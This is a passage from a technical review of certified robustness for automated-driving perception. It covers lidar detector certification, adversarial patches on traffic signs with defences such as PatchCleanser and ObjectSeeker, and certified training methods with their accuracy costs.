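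The paper's main claim is that certification is at most 48.39% higher for fusion than for a single sensor. This figure appears to come from CLOCs, which has a certified IoU in 30 of 62 scenarios (48.39%) for distances of 10 to 13 m or more, where both single-sensor detectors have none. The results show a larger gap for rotations of up to 25 degrees, where CLOCs has a certified IoU in 42 scenarios and the single-sensor detectors again have none.

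Fusion does not always improve robustness. CLOCs combines SECOND with a camera detector, so comparing it with SECOND alone comes closest to isolating the effect of adding a camera. At ±20 degrees, adding the camera raised the number of scenarios with certified confidence from 0 to 31 but lowered the number with certified IoU from 62 to 43. FocalsConv, which also uses both sensors, did worse than the camera alone when the distance varied. These results support choosing a particular fusion design, but they do not show that two sensors are generally more robust than one.

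A safety argument needs both conditions to hold in the same scenario, but the table counts them separately. At ±30 degrees, CLOCs could satisfy both in anywhere from two to 31 scenarios. Some of the zeros probably reflect loose bounds. COMMIT certified no scenarios for the smoothed MVX-Net, even though an attack that tried 6,000 angles never pushed the model's IoU below 0.5.

An IoU of 0.5 also allows large errors in distance. A box that covers only the far half of a 4.5 m car has an IoU of 0.5, and its near end is 2.25 m too far away. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because in the 2024 version every detector's certified share under rotation fell to zero at an IoU of about 0.6.

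The guarantee covers CARLA's rendering of the scene, with images of only 64 by 87 pixels. The scenarios come from 15 locations in the town that also supplied the training data, so the 62 results are not independent. MonoCon's average precision is 100% on the simulated test data but 19% on the moderate car-detection task of KITTI, which uses real recordings. This suggests the simulated task is far easier. Huang and colleagues went no further than 15 m because every detector's performance dropped sharply there, but the car in the braking example needs 26 m to stop. COMMIT can help engineers compare fusion designs and find angles at which they fail. To support a claim about a real car, someone would have to show that real scans and images change with angle and distance as CARLA's do.

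### What attacks reveal beyond the certificates

Two recent studies attacked lidar detectors without trying to certify them. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) tested six detectors, including PointPillars, PointRCNN and SECOND, with perturbations of increasing severity. At level 1, random points shift in random directions. At level 2, they all shift towards the object's centre, and at level 3 the outer points do so. Level 4 adds or removes points at random, and level 5 does so on the object's outline.

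The detectors withstood only level 1. Levels 2 to 5 use no information about the network and no optimisation, so the failures don't depend on a sophisticated attack. A detector can pass a test with random noise and still fail under a simple coordinated shift. A certificate for independent point shifts would have to cover both random noise and coordinated shifts.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink et al., 2026) compared two older detectors with two newer ones on the nuScenes and Waymo driving datasets. The table shows the percentage of average precision the detectors lost on nuScenes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists under three attacks that use knowledge of the network.

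| Detector | Grouping | Clean precision, all classes | Points added | Points shifted | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | Pillars | 35.9% | 36.5% | 23.9% | 17.7% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | Pillars | 66.9% | 54.8% | 38.9% | 41.1% |
| CenterPoint (older) | Voxels | 58.0% | 21.9% | 85.8% | 31.7% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | Voxels | 70.5% | 31.8% | 81.5% | 34.8% |

The newer detectors are more accurate on clean data but no more robust overall. Voxel detectors were most affected by shifted points and pillar detectors by added points, so the best architecture depends on which perturbations the safety case must cover. An attack without access to the network's internals had little effect, with losses below 3% on nuScenes.

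Chandorkar and colleagues also found that objects within 20 m, which have the most points, were about as vulnerable to shifted points as distant objects. Even when a detector found the object, the attacks often turned its box to the wrong angle, which could give a planner the wrong heading for a cyclist. They suspect that FocalFormer3D's attention mechanism spreads disturbances to an object from points far away from it. If so, a certificate that covers only changes to a pedestrian's own points would leave out other changes that can affect the detection.

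Neither 3DCertify nor COMMIT covers these failures. 3DCertify allows independent shifts but only for single shapes, and COMMIT certifies a road-scene detector but only for one car that turns or changes its distance. Lorenz and colleagues mention a smoothing method that certifies point-cloud networks against the addition or deletion of a few points, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

### Proving limits for a classical detector

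Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, don't use a network for the most basic task, detecting obstacles. They looked at four fatal crashes of automated vehicles with published investigation reports, and in each the system either failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it. They argue that avoiding a collision requires finding the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross, but doesn't require identifying the obstacle.

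An older lidar algorithm, Depth Clustering, can supply this information. It computes the slope between consecutive points in a vertical column of the scan. The slope is shallow on flat road and steep on an obstacle. Because this rule is explicit geometry, an engineer can work out which obstacles the algorithm must detect. Bansal and colleagues call the result a detectability model. Their simplest example is a minimum height that grows with distance, y ≥ ax + b, where a and b depend on the lidar.

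*Perception Simplex* (2022) and a later study of air taxis, *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), use the same analysis. The first paper explains that the algorithm has to check three consecutive points to detect an obstacle. The second gives a simplified, conservative rule, under which two consecutive returns from the obstacle guarantee detection if it is within the sensor's range and its surfaces are too large to fit between the beams.

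Suppose a car's lidar has beams 0.4 degrees apart vertically. An upright surface is certain to receive two of them if its height is at least twice the gap between beams:

$$h \ge 2 \times 0.00698 \times d.$$

At 27 m, this is 38 cm, so the rule covers a standing pedestrian. A person lying on the road, 25 cm high, is certain to produce two returns only within about 18 m. With the half-second delay and braking of the earlier example, the car can stop in that distance from 43 km/h (12 m/s) but not from 54 km/h. The proof about the detector therefore implies a speed limit, and it covers every scan that meets the conditions, not only those close to a recorded one.

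The algorithm also needs little compute. Bansal and colleagues cite a processing time of 40 milliseconds for 169,600 points on a single core of an embedded computer.

The method doesn't identify what objects are, so it can't read a sign or use an object's type to predict where it will go. The car still needs its neural networks for ordinary driving. The classical detector could run alongside them and trigger the brakes when they miss something in the car's path. Bansal and colleagues deliberately limit their analysis to missed obstacles, so it doesn't limit braking for obstacles that aren't there. They also require a strict bound on how far the system can overestimate distance.

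The guarantee depends on the returns reaching the sensor. A very dark surface may reflect too little light, and an attacker may be able to suppress points, as in the removal attacks on the neural detectors. In either case, the obstacle does not meet the conditions of the proof, and the algorithm may miss it too.

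## Certifying against adversarial patches on road signs and in scenes

An attacker can cause errors in a car's camera-based perception without access to the car by putting a printed sticker, called an adversarial patch, on a road sign or another object in view. The perturbation sets for noise, light and camera movement don't include such patches, so certifying against them requires a separate set and method.

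### The patch threat

The attacker may choose any pixel values inside one region of limited size, anywhere in the image, but can't change anything outside it. Let r be an array that is 0 inside the region and 1 elsewhere, R the set of permitted regions and z an arbitrary image. The perturbation set is

$$S(x) = \{\, r \odot x + (1-r) \odot z \;:\; r \in R \,\},$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

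A norm ball is a poor model of a patch attack. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers 2.4% of a 128 by 128 colour image. Turning that region from black to white changes 1,200 values by the full range, so any L-infinity ball around the original image that contains the result also contains every other possible image. The L2 length of the change is √1200, or 34.6, about 245 times the benchmarks' budget of 0.14. An L2 ball of that size would allow the attacker to change every value in the image by 40 grey levels.

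The patch model also does not cover some effects of a real sticker. Optics, demosaicing and compression spread the sticker's influence to neighbouring pixels, so the modelled patch has to be a few pixels larger than the sticker. A very bright sticker can change the exposure of the whole image.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, review attacks that don't fit the threat model, including projectors and lasers aimed at signs, artificial shadows and semi-transparent stickers on the camera. Their own attack uses a printed patch that follows the edge of the sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it. A ring 7 mm wide around a 60 cm sign has a slightly smaller area than a 12 cm square sticker, but the smallest square that contains the ring is as large as the sign, so a defence built for square stickers of that size offers no guarantee against it.

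### How PatchCleanser certifies a label

Covering an adversarial patch would remove its influence, but its location is unknown. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a set of blank masks, chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

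Suppose an image has 6 by 6 cells and the sticker covers 2 by 2. Masks of 3 by 3 cells that start at the first, third or fourth cell along each axis are enough to cover the sticker wherever it is. There are nine such masks and 25 possible sticker positions.

The defended classifier first classifies the image under each mask separately. If all nine predictions agree, it returns the shared label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If all these two-mask predictions match the first mask's prediction, it returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

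For example, a sticker in the bottom right corner of a stop sign might make the network read "80". Only one of the nine masks covers this corner completely, so the network could read "80" under eight masks and "stop" under one. The classifier then keeps the mask that produced "stop" and adds each of the other eight in turn. If the network still reads "stop" every time, the classifier returns "stop" after 17 evaluations in total.

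To certify an image, the engineer checks that the network gives the correct label for the clean image under every pair of masks and every single mask. Nine masks make 36 pairs, so the check takes 45 evaluations. If all 45 are correct, no permitted sticker can make the defended classifier return a wrong label. The proof uses the mask that covers the sticker, and considers each way the classifier could return an answer:

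- A unanimous first round can't be wrong, because the covering mask produces the same image as it would without the sticker, and the network labels that image correctly.
- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks is the covering mask. With the sticker hidden, the network returns the correct label and breaks the agreement.
- A wrong majority label can't be the final answer, because the covering mask would then be in the minority with the correct label. All its second-round predictions are correct, so it would have passed.

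The check requires the true label and an image without a sticker, so it works on recordings. In traffic, the classifier outputs a label but doesn't indicate whether a clean version of the frame would have passed the check.

Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks and a vision transformer to certify 62.1% of ImageNet test photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on unpatched images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Processing each image took 672 milliseconds, but only 100 are available at ten frames a second. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds and lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

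Certifying against stronger attackers lowers certified accuracy and requires more computation. On 500 images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image to 49.8% for any rectangle of up to that area. It was 45.8% for two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% for one 2% square. Certifying against two patches requires evaluating combinations of up to four masks, which, with 36 masks, increases the number of evaluations per image from 666 to 66,711.

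*CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified recovery, in which the label stays correct, from certified detection, in which any change of label triggers a warning. Certified detection is the weaker guarantee and is easier to obtain. Minority Reports, an earlier defence that gives warnings, reached 74.3% in Xiang and colleagues' comparison, but its advantage disappeared when they set it to the same clean accuracy as PatchCleanser. With certified detection, an attacker can trigger the warning deliberately, and the car must then get the speed limit from another source.

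### Why traffic signs are difficult

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to the 43-class German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They trained on 26,640 images and tested on 2,000 of the 12,630 test images. The patch was a square covering 2.4% of the image. If an image shows a 60 cm sign in a frame 75 cm wide, the patch is equivalent to a sticker about 12 cm square.

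With normal training, the defence certified almost nothing. The symbol that identifies a sign is small and central, so a single mask can hide it. For the smaller of the two networks, a mask at the border gave an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four central masks gave 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate. Certification requires all 666 predictions to be correct, so a single mask position that causes an error prevents it.

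Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the networks on images partly covered by random pairs of the defence's masks. In half the cases, they drew one mask in the pair from the middle of the grid. They left the defence unchanged, so the proof still applies. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Certified | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended |
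|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With normal training, the defence made accuracy under attack slightly worse, because the networks made errors on the masked images. Mask-aware training reversed this. For ResNet-50, it lowered clean accuracy with the defence in place by 2.4 points, a small loss in exchange for certifiability.

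The attack results are weaker evidence than the certificates. Saxena and colleagues optimised the patches against the undefended network and inserted them digitally, at one random position per image, although they call them "real". An attacker who knows about the masks could reduce accuracy further. On these 2,000 images, the defended ResNet-50's accuracy under the worst permitted attack is between 60.0% and 85.7%.

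The gain in certified accuracy may also be overstated. The networks labelled "original PatchCleanser" in the comparison were trained normally, without Cutout, a method that blanks out parts of the training images. PatchCleanser does fine-tune its networks with Cutout, as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains. Cutout alone might therefore account for some of the increase from 4.8% to 60.0%. Each network was also trained only once.

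Speed-limit signs need their own certified accuracy figure, which Saxena and colleagues don't give for the mask-aware networks. If two masks hide everything that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign, the network has no valid basis for telling them apart. It could default to "30" whenever the digits are hidden, and might then get certificates for 30 signs and none for 80 signs. Or it could rely on accidental features of the dataset, such as the background. An assessor should ask for certified accuracy by class, and for the confusions between signs that matter most for driving.

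Part of the difficulty comes from the masks, which are much larger than the patch. For the 20-pixel patch, each mask in a grid of 36 must be 38 pixels wide, which gives it 3.6 times the patch's area. A grid of 100 masks would reduce the width to 30 pixels, but certification would take 5,050 evaluations per image instead of 666.

### CertMask and the cost of a single round

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid the second round. Its masks cover every possible patch position k times, and the classifier labels each masked image. If the labels disagree and one appears exactly k times, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The paper reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 percentage points more than PatchCleanser with the same type of network.

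The number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of masks n, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with n². But CertMask uses many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, with masks of 48 pixels and k = 3 × 2, its formula gives

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

evaluations for every image. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 36 when the first round is unanimous and at most 666 when it isn't. With k = 1, CertMask would need 196. Lyu and colleagues publish no run times to support the claim of greater efficiency.

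A bigger concern is that the paper's theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the vote returns the correct label. Suppose six masks cover a sticker on a stop sign completely, and ten more hide enough of it for the network to predict "stop". The other 1,160 predictions are "80". Because "stop" appears 16 times instead of exactly six, the classifier returns the majority label, "80". This can happen even if the network classifies the clean sign correctly under every mask. Without a proof that covers the vote, an assessor shouldn't accept the 75.5% as certified recovery.

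### Detectors and hidden pedestrians

A sign classifier receives an image in which an earlier step has already located the sign. A patch can attack that step, or hide a pedestrian from the detector. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends patch certificates to images with several labels, but a label such as "pedestrian" does not give the pedestrian's position.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) also certifies positions, though loosely. It splits the image in two 60 times, along 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, and runs an ordinary detector on each of the 120 parts and on the full image. Any line that misses the patch leaves one part free of it. ObjectSeeker discards a box found in a part if a single full-image box covers more than 60% of that box. It merges the remaining boxes from the parts that overlap strongly, and outputs the results along with the full-image boxes.

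To certify an object, the engineer checks every permitted patch position. For each position, the detector must find a box in at least one patch-free half-image that guarantees a correct final detection, even if the attacker controls every other box. By default, a detection counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the object at all.

The table gives certified recall, the share of all labelled objects that pass this test, for a square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are both collections of everyday photographs. The detectors were set to find 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images. A patch counts as far if it is more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object.

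| Detector and dataset | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

If the attacker can place the patch anywhere, the last column applies, because a patch on the object is the hardest case. Many of these failures are unavoidable because 47% of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, which can hide them completely.

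The same patch size would be very large for the pedestrian in the braking example. In a frame from SMIRK's camera, 1% is a square of 60 by 60 pixels. If a person 1.7 m tall is 100 pixels high in the frame, a patch that size at the same distance is one metre across. A print 30 cm wide on the person's jacket would cover 0.09% of the frame. For a driving system, it makes more sense to set the patch size in centimetres on the object and convert it to pixels at each distance.

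A certified detection can still be useless for braking. Suppose the best half-image shows the top 60 of the pedestrian's 100 pixels of height, and the detector draws a box exactly around them. ObjectSeeker certifies the pedestrian because at least 36% of the body (0.6 × 60%) will lie inside some final box. But an attacker who creates a box just over 36 pixels high on the full image can make ObjectSeeker discard the 60-pixel box. A car that infers distance from box height could then estimate that the pedestrian, who is 26 m away, is more than 70 m away. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that a box around the entire image would satisfy the test.

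Another version certifies an IoU of at least 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects. As shown earlier, an IoU of 0.5 still allows the estimated distance to the object to be wrong by a factor of two. Neither version limits false detections, so a patch could still make the car brake for an object that isn't there.

ObjectSeeker needs 121 detector runs per frame, or 1,210 a second for a ten-frame-per-second camera. Xiang and colleagues reduced the delay to 40 milliseconds on VOC with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. They also suggest running the defence on only some frames, which would leave the others unprotected.

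### From a misread sign to a dangerous car

Ji and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% for their edge patches and confirm with printed signs that the attack works from several distances and angles. These results are for sign-recognition networks and don't show how often a production car would act on the wrong reading, because the car may combine many frames and compare the result with a map.

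Combining frames helps if the attack works only occasionally. Suppose a sign is legible from 60 m down to 15 m, and a car approaching at 15 m/s captures it in 30 frames. A majority vote gives the correct speed limit if the sticker fools the network in nine of those frames, but the wrong one if it fools the network in 27. Unlike sensor noise, a sticker is present in every frame, so its errors are likely to persist.

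A map can catch a sign misread as 80 where the stored limit is 50. It is least useful at roadworks, where a temporary sign should override the stored limit. A car that always obeys the lower of the stored limit and the sign reading is protected against stickers that raise the reading above the stored limit, but an attacker could still make it slow down abruptly on a motorway. Engineers therefore have to test attacks on the complete system, with its map and tracking active, and trace which wrong readings reach the controller.

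Whether a patch certificate counts as security or safety evidence depends on the cause of the patch. Certified accuracy is a poor measure of protection against an attacker, who can look for a sign without a certificate. If each of ten signs along a route had an independent 60% chance of being certified, there would be only a 0.6% chance that all ten were. The security argument has to rest on which signs an attacker can reach, what they could gain and how soon someone would remove the patch.

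Mud, leaves and ordinary graffiti appear on signs regardless of how easily the network misreads them. The patch model allows any content, so a certificate also covers these marks if they fit inside the region, and the share of signs certified can be used to bound how often they cause a misreading. If one sign in 1,000 has such a mark, and 60% of marked and unmarked signs alike are certified, at most four signs in 10,000 are both marked and open to a misreading because of it. To support this claim, the engineer needs a survey of real signs that shows how common the marks are and how many fit the assumed size, which snow covering half a sign would not.

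## Training for certifiability and what it costs in accuracy

Mask-aware training made traffic-sign networks certifiable against patches and lowered the larger network's clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Training for certifiability against small changes to every pixel usually reduces accuracy much more. An engineer who needs such certificates generally has to train the network for them and decide how much clean accuracy to give up.

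### Why verifiers fail on normally trained networks

Standard training optimizes only for correct answers on the training images. A very small change to an image may therefore change the resulting network's answer, in which case the network isn't robust around that image and can't be certified as such.

Adversarial training addresses this weakness by attacking each training image and training the network on the result. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the network's loss. The resulting networks are still hard to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its adversarially trained network classified 72.4% of the test images correctly under a strong attack with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, but the verifier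 could not certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

Loose bounds are the main obstacle to verifying adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training doesn't keep the verifier's computed ranges narrow, so they widen from layer to layer until they no longer determine which neurons are active. Branch-and-bound then has too many cases to check.

### Putting the bound into the training loss

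Certified training applies the usual loss to a lower bound on the margin by which the correct class outscores the others, instead of to the actual margin. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes this bound for each training image. With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The small network used earlier to explain verifiers, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, shows the effect. The interval limit on its margin was −0.5, which gives an IBP loss of 0.97. If training reduces the weight on both ReLU terms from 1 to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.55 and the interval limit rises to 0.3, which is positive, so plain intervals can prove the property.

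The altered network also responds less to x. Suppose x = 2 represents an image with no pedestrian. The original network correctly reports none, with a margin of −0.5, but the altered network has a margin of 0.3 and reports a pedestrian. Smaller weights tighten the bounds but make it harder to separate inputs that really differ.

In a deep network, the interval limit can be so pessimistic that training on it alone suppresses useful features. Recent methods therefore mix it with the adversarial loss. MTL-IBP, one of the most effective, uses

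$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The adversarial loss may underestimate the worst-case loss, because the attack can miss the worst input, and the IBP loss overestimates it. SABR, another training method, computes intervals only for a small box around the attacked image. Neither the adversarial loss nor the SABR loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness, and a verifier has to check each image after training.

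The weight α controls the balance. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 for their own method, AD-CERT, which replaces the adversarial loss with a comparison to an adversarially trained "teacher" network. As they lowered α, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Setting α too high can therefore reduce both clean and certified accuracy.

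Training with linear relaxation usually gives worse results than training with intervals, even though its bounds are tighter. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to abrupt jumps in the loss, which make it harder to minimise.

### What the benchmarks show

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the same type of seven-layer network. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes. The first five columns of results come from Mao and colleagues and the last two from Melis and colleagues.

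| Images and budget | Standard, clean | PGD, clean | PGD, attacked | MTL-IBP, clean | MTL-IBP, certified | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 93.8 | 98.7 | 93.9 | 98.9 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 78.8 | 64.4 | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 | 78.7 | 35.9 | 54.3 | 35.4 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
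| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 40.1 | 28.2 |

Training for certifiability barely reduces accuracy on digits. On CIFAR-10, it reduces clean accuracy by about 12 percentage points at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 37 points at 8/255, where the verifier certifies only about a third of the images. The budget derived earlier for ordinary camera noise was even larger, at 11.2/255.

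On the photographs at 2/255 and 1/255, adversarial training beats certified training on both clean and attacked accuracy. But certified training lets us bound a network's robust accuracy more tightly. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an attack on the MTL-IBP network left 67.7% of images correct, so its true robust accuracy on the test set lies between the certified 64.4% and 67.7%. For the PGD network, we know only that robust accuracy is at most 72.4%.

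These figures are single points on a curve. Changing α moves a method between high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy, so a comparison of two published results can mistake a different setting for a better method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, instead searched for each method's whole curve, the settings at which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They tried 300 settings per method for each benchmark. The table compares some points on their curves with the earlier results of Mao and colleagues. (CROWN-IBP combines intervals with linear relaxation.)

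| Images and budget | Method | Earlier, clean / certified | Retuned, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 82.0 / 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP alone | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Much of the apparent improvement from one method to the next disappears. SABR's lead in clean accuracy over the older CROWN-IBP shrinks from 10.3 points to 5.6. At 8/255, all four methods compared, including plain IBP, perform about equally well. At the smaller budgets, SABR is the better choice for an engineer who needs high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP is better for one who needs as many certificates as possible.

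The retuned figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues followed the usual practice in the field of choosing settings on the test set, which they call "clearly problematic". When they chose settings on separate images, every method's curve for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was worse. This also makes it harder to judge Melis and colleagues' claim to the best certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Their 28.2% is below the retuned 30.7%, but test-set tuning may explain part of the difference.

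Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 did not change which settings lay on the CIFAR-10 curves, and it reduced total verification time for SABR at 2/255 from 1,585 hours to 227.

### Training a driving network with a tolerance

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, Tiny ImageNet images are 64 by 64, and every image has a single label. The results are weak evidence of how much training for certifiability would reduce the accuracy of a detector that has to find a pedestrian in a full camera frame.

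*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) was an early attempt with road images. Cheng, who also led the Audi study described earlier, trained a network to estimate the horizontal position of the lane centre in images from the TuSimple motorway dataset. When a person quickly labels the same image twice, the two labels often differ by 10 pixels, so the training treats any estimate within a set tolerance of the label as correct.

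To add robustness, Cheng lets the neuron values in a layer near the output vary by a small amount and computes the resulting interval for the estimate. The loss penalises only the part of the interval outside the tolerance. With a label of 320, a tolerance of 10 and an interval from 305 to 342, the interval overshoots by 5 pixels on one side and 12 on the other. The average overshoot is 8.5, and the loss is its square, 72.25. A perception contract could set the tolerance. For the braking car, training could penalise any interval in which the pedestrian's box falls below 0.91 of its true height.

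Cheng applied the method to six networks and measured how strong a simple one-step attack had to be to shift the estimate by 80 pixels. For some networks, most images required a stronger attack than before, but others showed little difference. Average accuracy hardly changed. The guarantee covers changes in the chosen layer, not in the pixels, and only around training images. It also holds only if the loss reaches zero, which never happened in practice.

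According to *LipSSD*, Nirala and Sarkar (2025) used IBP to train and certify a modified YOLOv2 detector on 128 by 128 pixel crops of runways.

### Limiting sensitivity by design

Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid loose bounds in a different way. The designer limits how far each layer can stretch a change in its input. If no layer can increase the L2 length of a change, the whole network can't either. The gap between two class scores can then change by at most √2 times the length of the input change, so the Lipschitz check described earlier becomes

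$$\text{margin} > \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

For the benchmarks' L2 budget of 36/255, the margin has to exceed about 0.2.

Such a network is hard to keep accurate. If each layer shrinks some changes, useful differences between images fade as they pass through. Designers therefore use weight matrices that preserve length as far as possible, and replace ReLU with a function that sorts values within small groups without shrinking them.

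SortNet, a classifier with a similar built-in limit, can beat IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues report that it has a clean accuracy of 54.8% and a certified accuracy of 40.4%, the latter 4.6 points higher than AD-CERT's. But at 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.9%, compared with 65.1% for AD-CERT.

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues apply the constraints to the SSD detector. They built a strict version, LipSSD, and a looser one, SLipSSD, which rescales the layers to gain accuracy. The table gives mean average precision in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for Pascal VOC's everyday photographs and KITTI's road scenes. The three attacks try to change the class scores, the box positions and whether the network detects objects at all.

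| Dataset and L2 budget | Detector | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |

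On KITTI, the strict version lost 3 points of clean precision and the looser one lost none. Both withstood the attacks far better than the original. On Pascal VOC, the strict version lost 22 points. Lébé and colleagues suggest that robustness is harder to achieve on such varied images. The constraints also rule out pretrained weights, and this may lower clean precision. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary detector, but the finished detector runs just as fast.

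The KITTI attack is small. An L2 budget of 1, spread evenly over a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel colour image, changes each value by 0.14 grey levels. Noise of 2 grey levels in the same image has an L2 norm of about 14, although random noise does much less damage than an attack with the same norm. At a budget of 3, the box attack reduced LipSSD to 48.9% and SSD to 7.0%.

All these gains are empirical, and a better attack could reduce them. Lébé and colleagues write that their work "does not provide a certified detector". They constrained the part of the network that produces class scores but not the final layers that place the boxes, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous values. A bound on the class scores would therefore not limit how much an attack could shrink a pedestrian's box.

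### Whether the loss is fundamental

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) argue that no training method can avoid this loss of accuracy. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, because some inputs could belong to more than one class. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. Requiring robustness raises this minimum, because the answer has to stay correct throughout the perturbation set, even where the set reaches into another class.

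A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose two equally common classes are spread evenly, A between 0 and 1 and B between 1 and 2. A classifier that switches at 1 is always right on unaltered inputs. But with a budget of 0.1, every input between 0.9 and 1.1 can cross the boundary, so robust accuracy is 90%, and moving the boundary doesn't improve it.

Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. They compare this with a best published result of 62.84%, which is SABR's original figure for perturbations of up to 2/255, so their limit presumably applies to that size too. AD-CERT has since reached 65.1%, which leaves at most about 2.4 percentage points to gain if the limit is right.

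The limit depends on how close the classes are. If the two classes in the example were 0.2 apart, a boundary in the middle would make every input robust. Mangal and colleagues assume a gap of at least 2ε between classes in their theorem about certified accuracy. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Zhang and Sun had to estimate the overlap from data.

The adversarially trained PGD network has 72.4% accuracy under attack, which is above the supposed limit for any classifier and so gives a reason to doubt that limit. This doesn't refute the limit, since the attack may have missed some changes that cause misclassification. But the limit could only be right if the attack missed them for about 5% of the test images.

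Results at 8/255 suggest that present methods cause part of the loss. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP-based training has stopped improving at this budget, and its certified accuracy stays near 35%. SortNet reaches 40.4%, so the images themselves do not cause this plateau.

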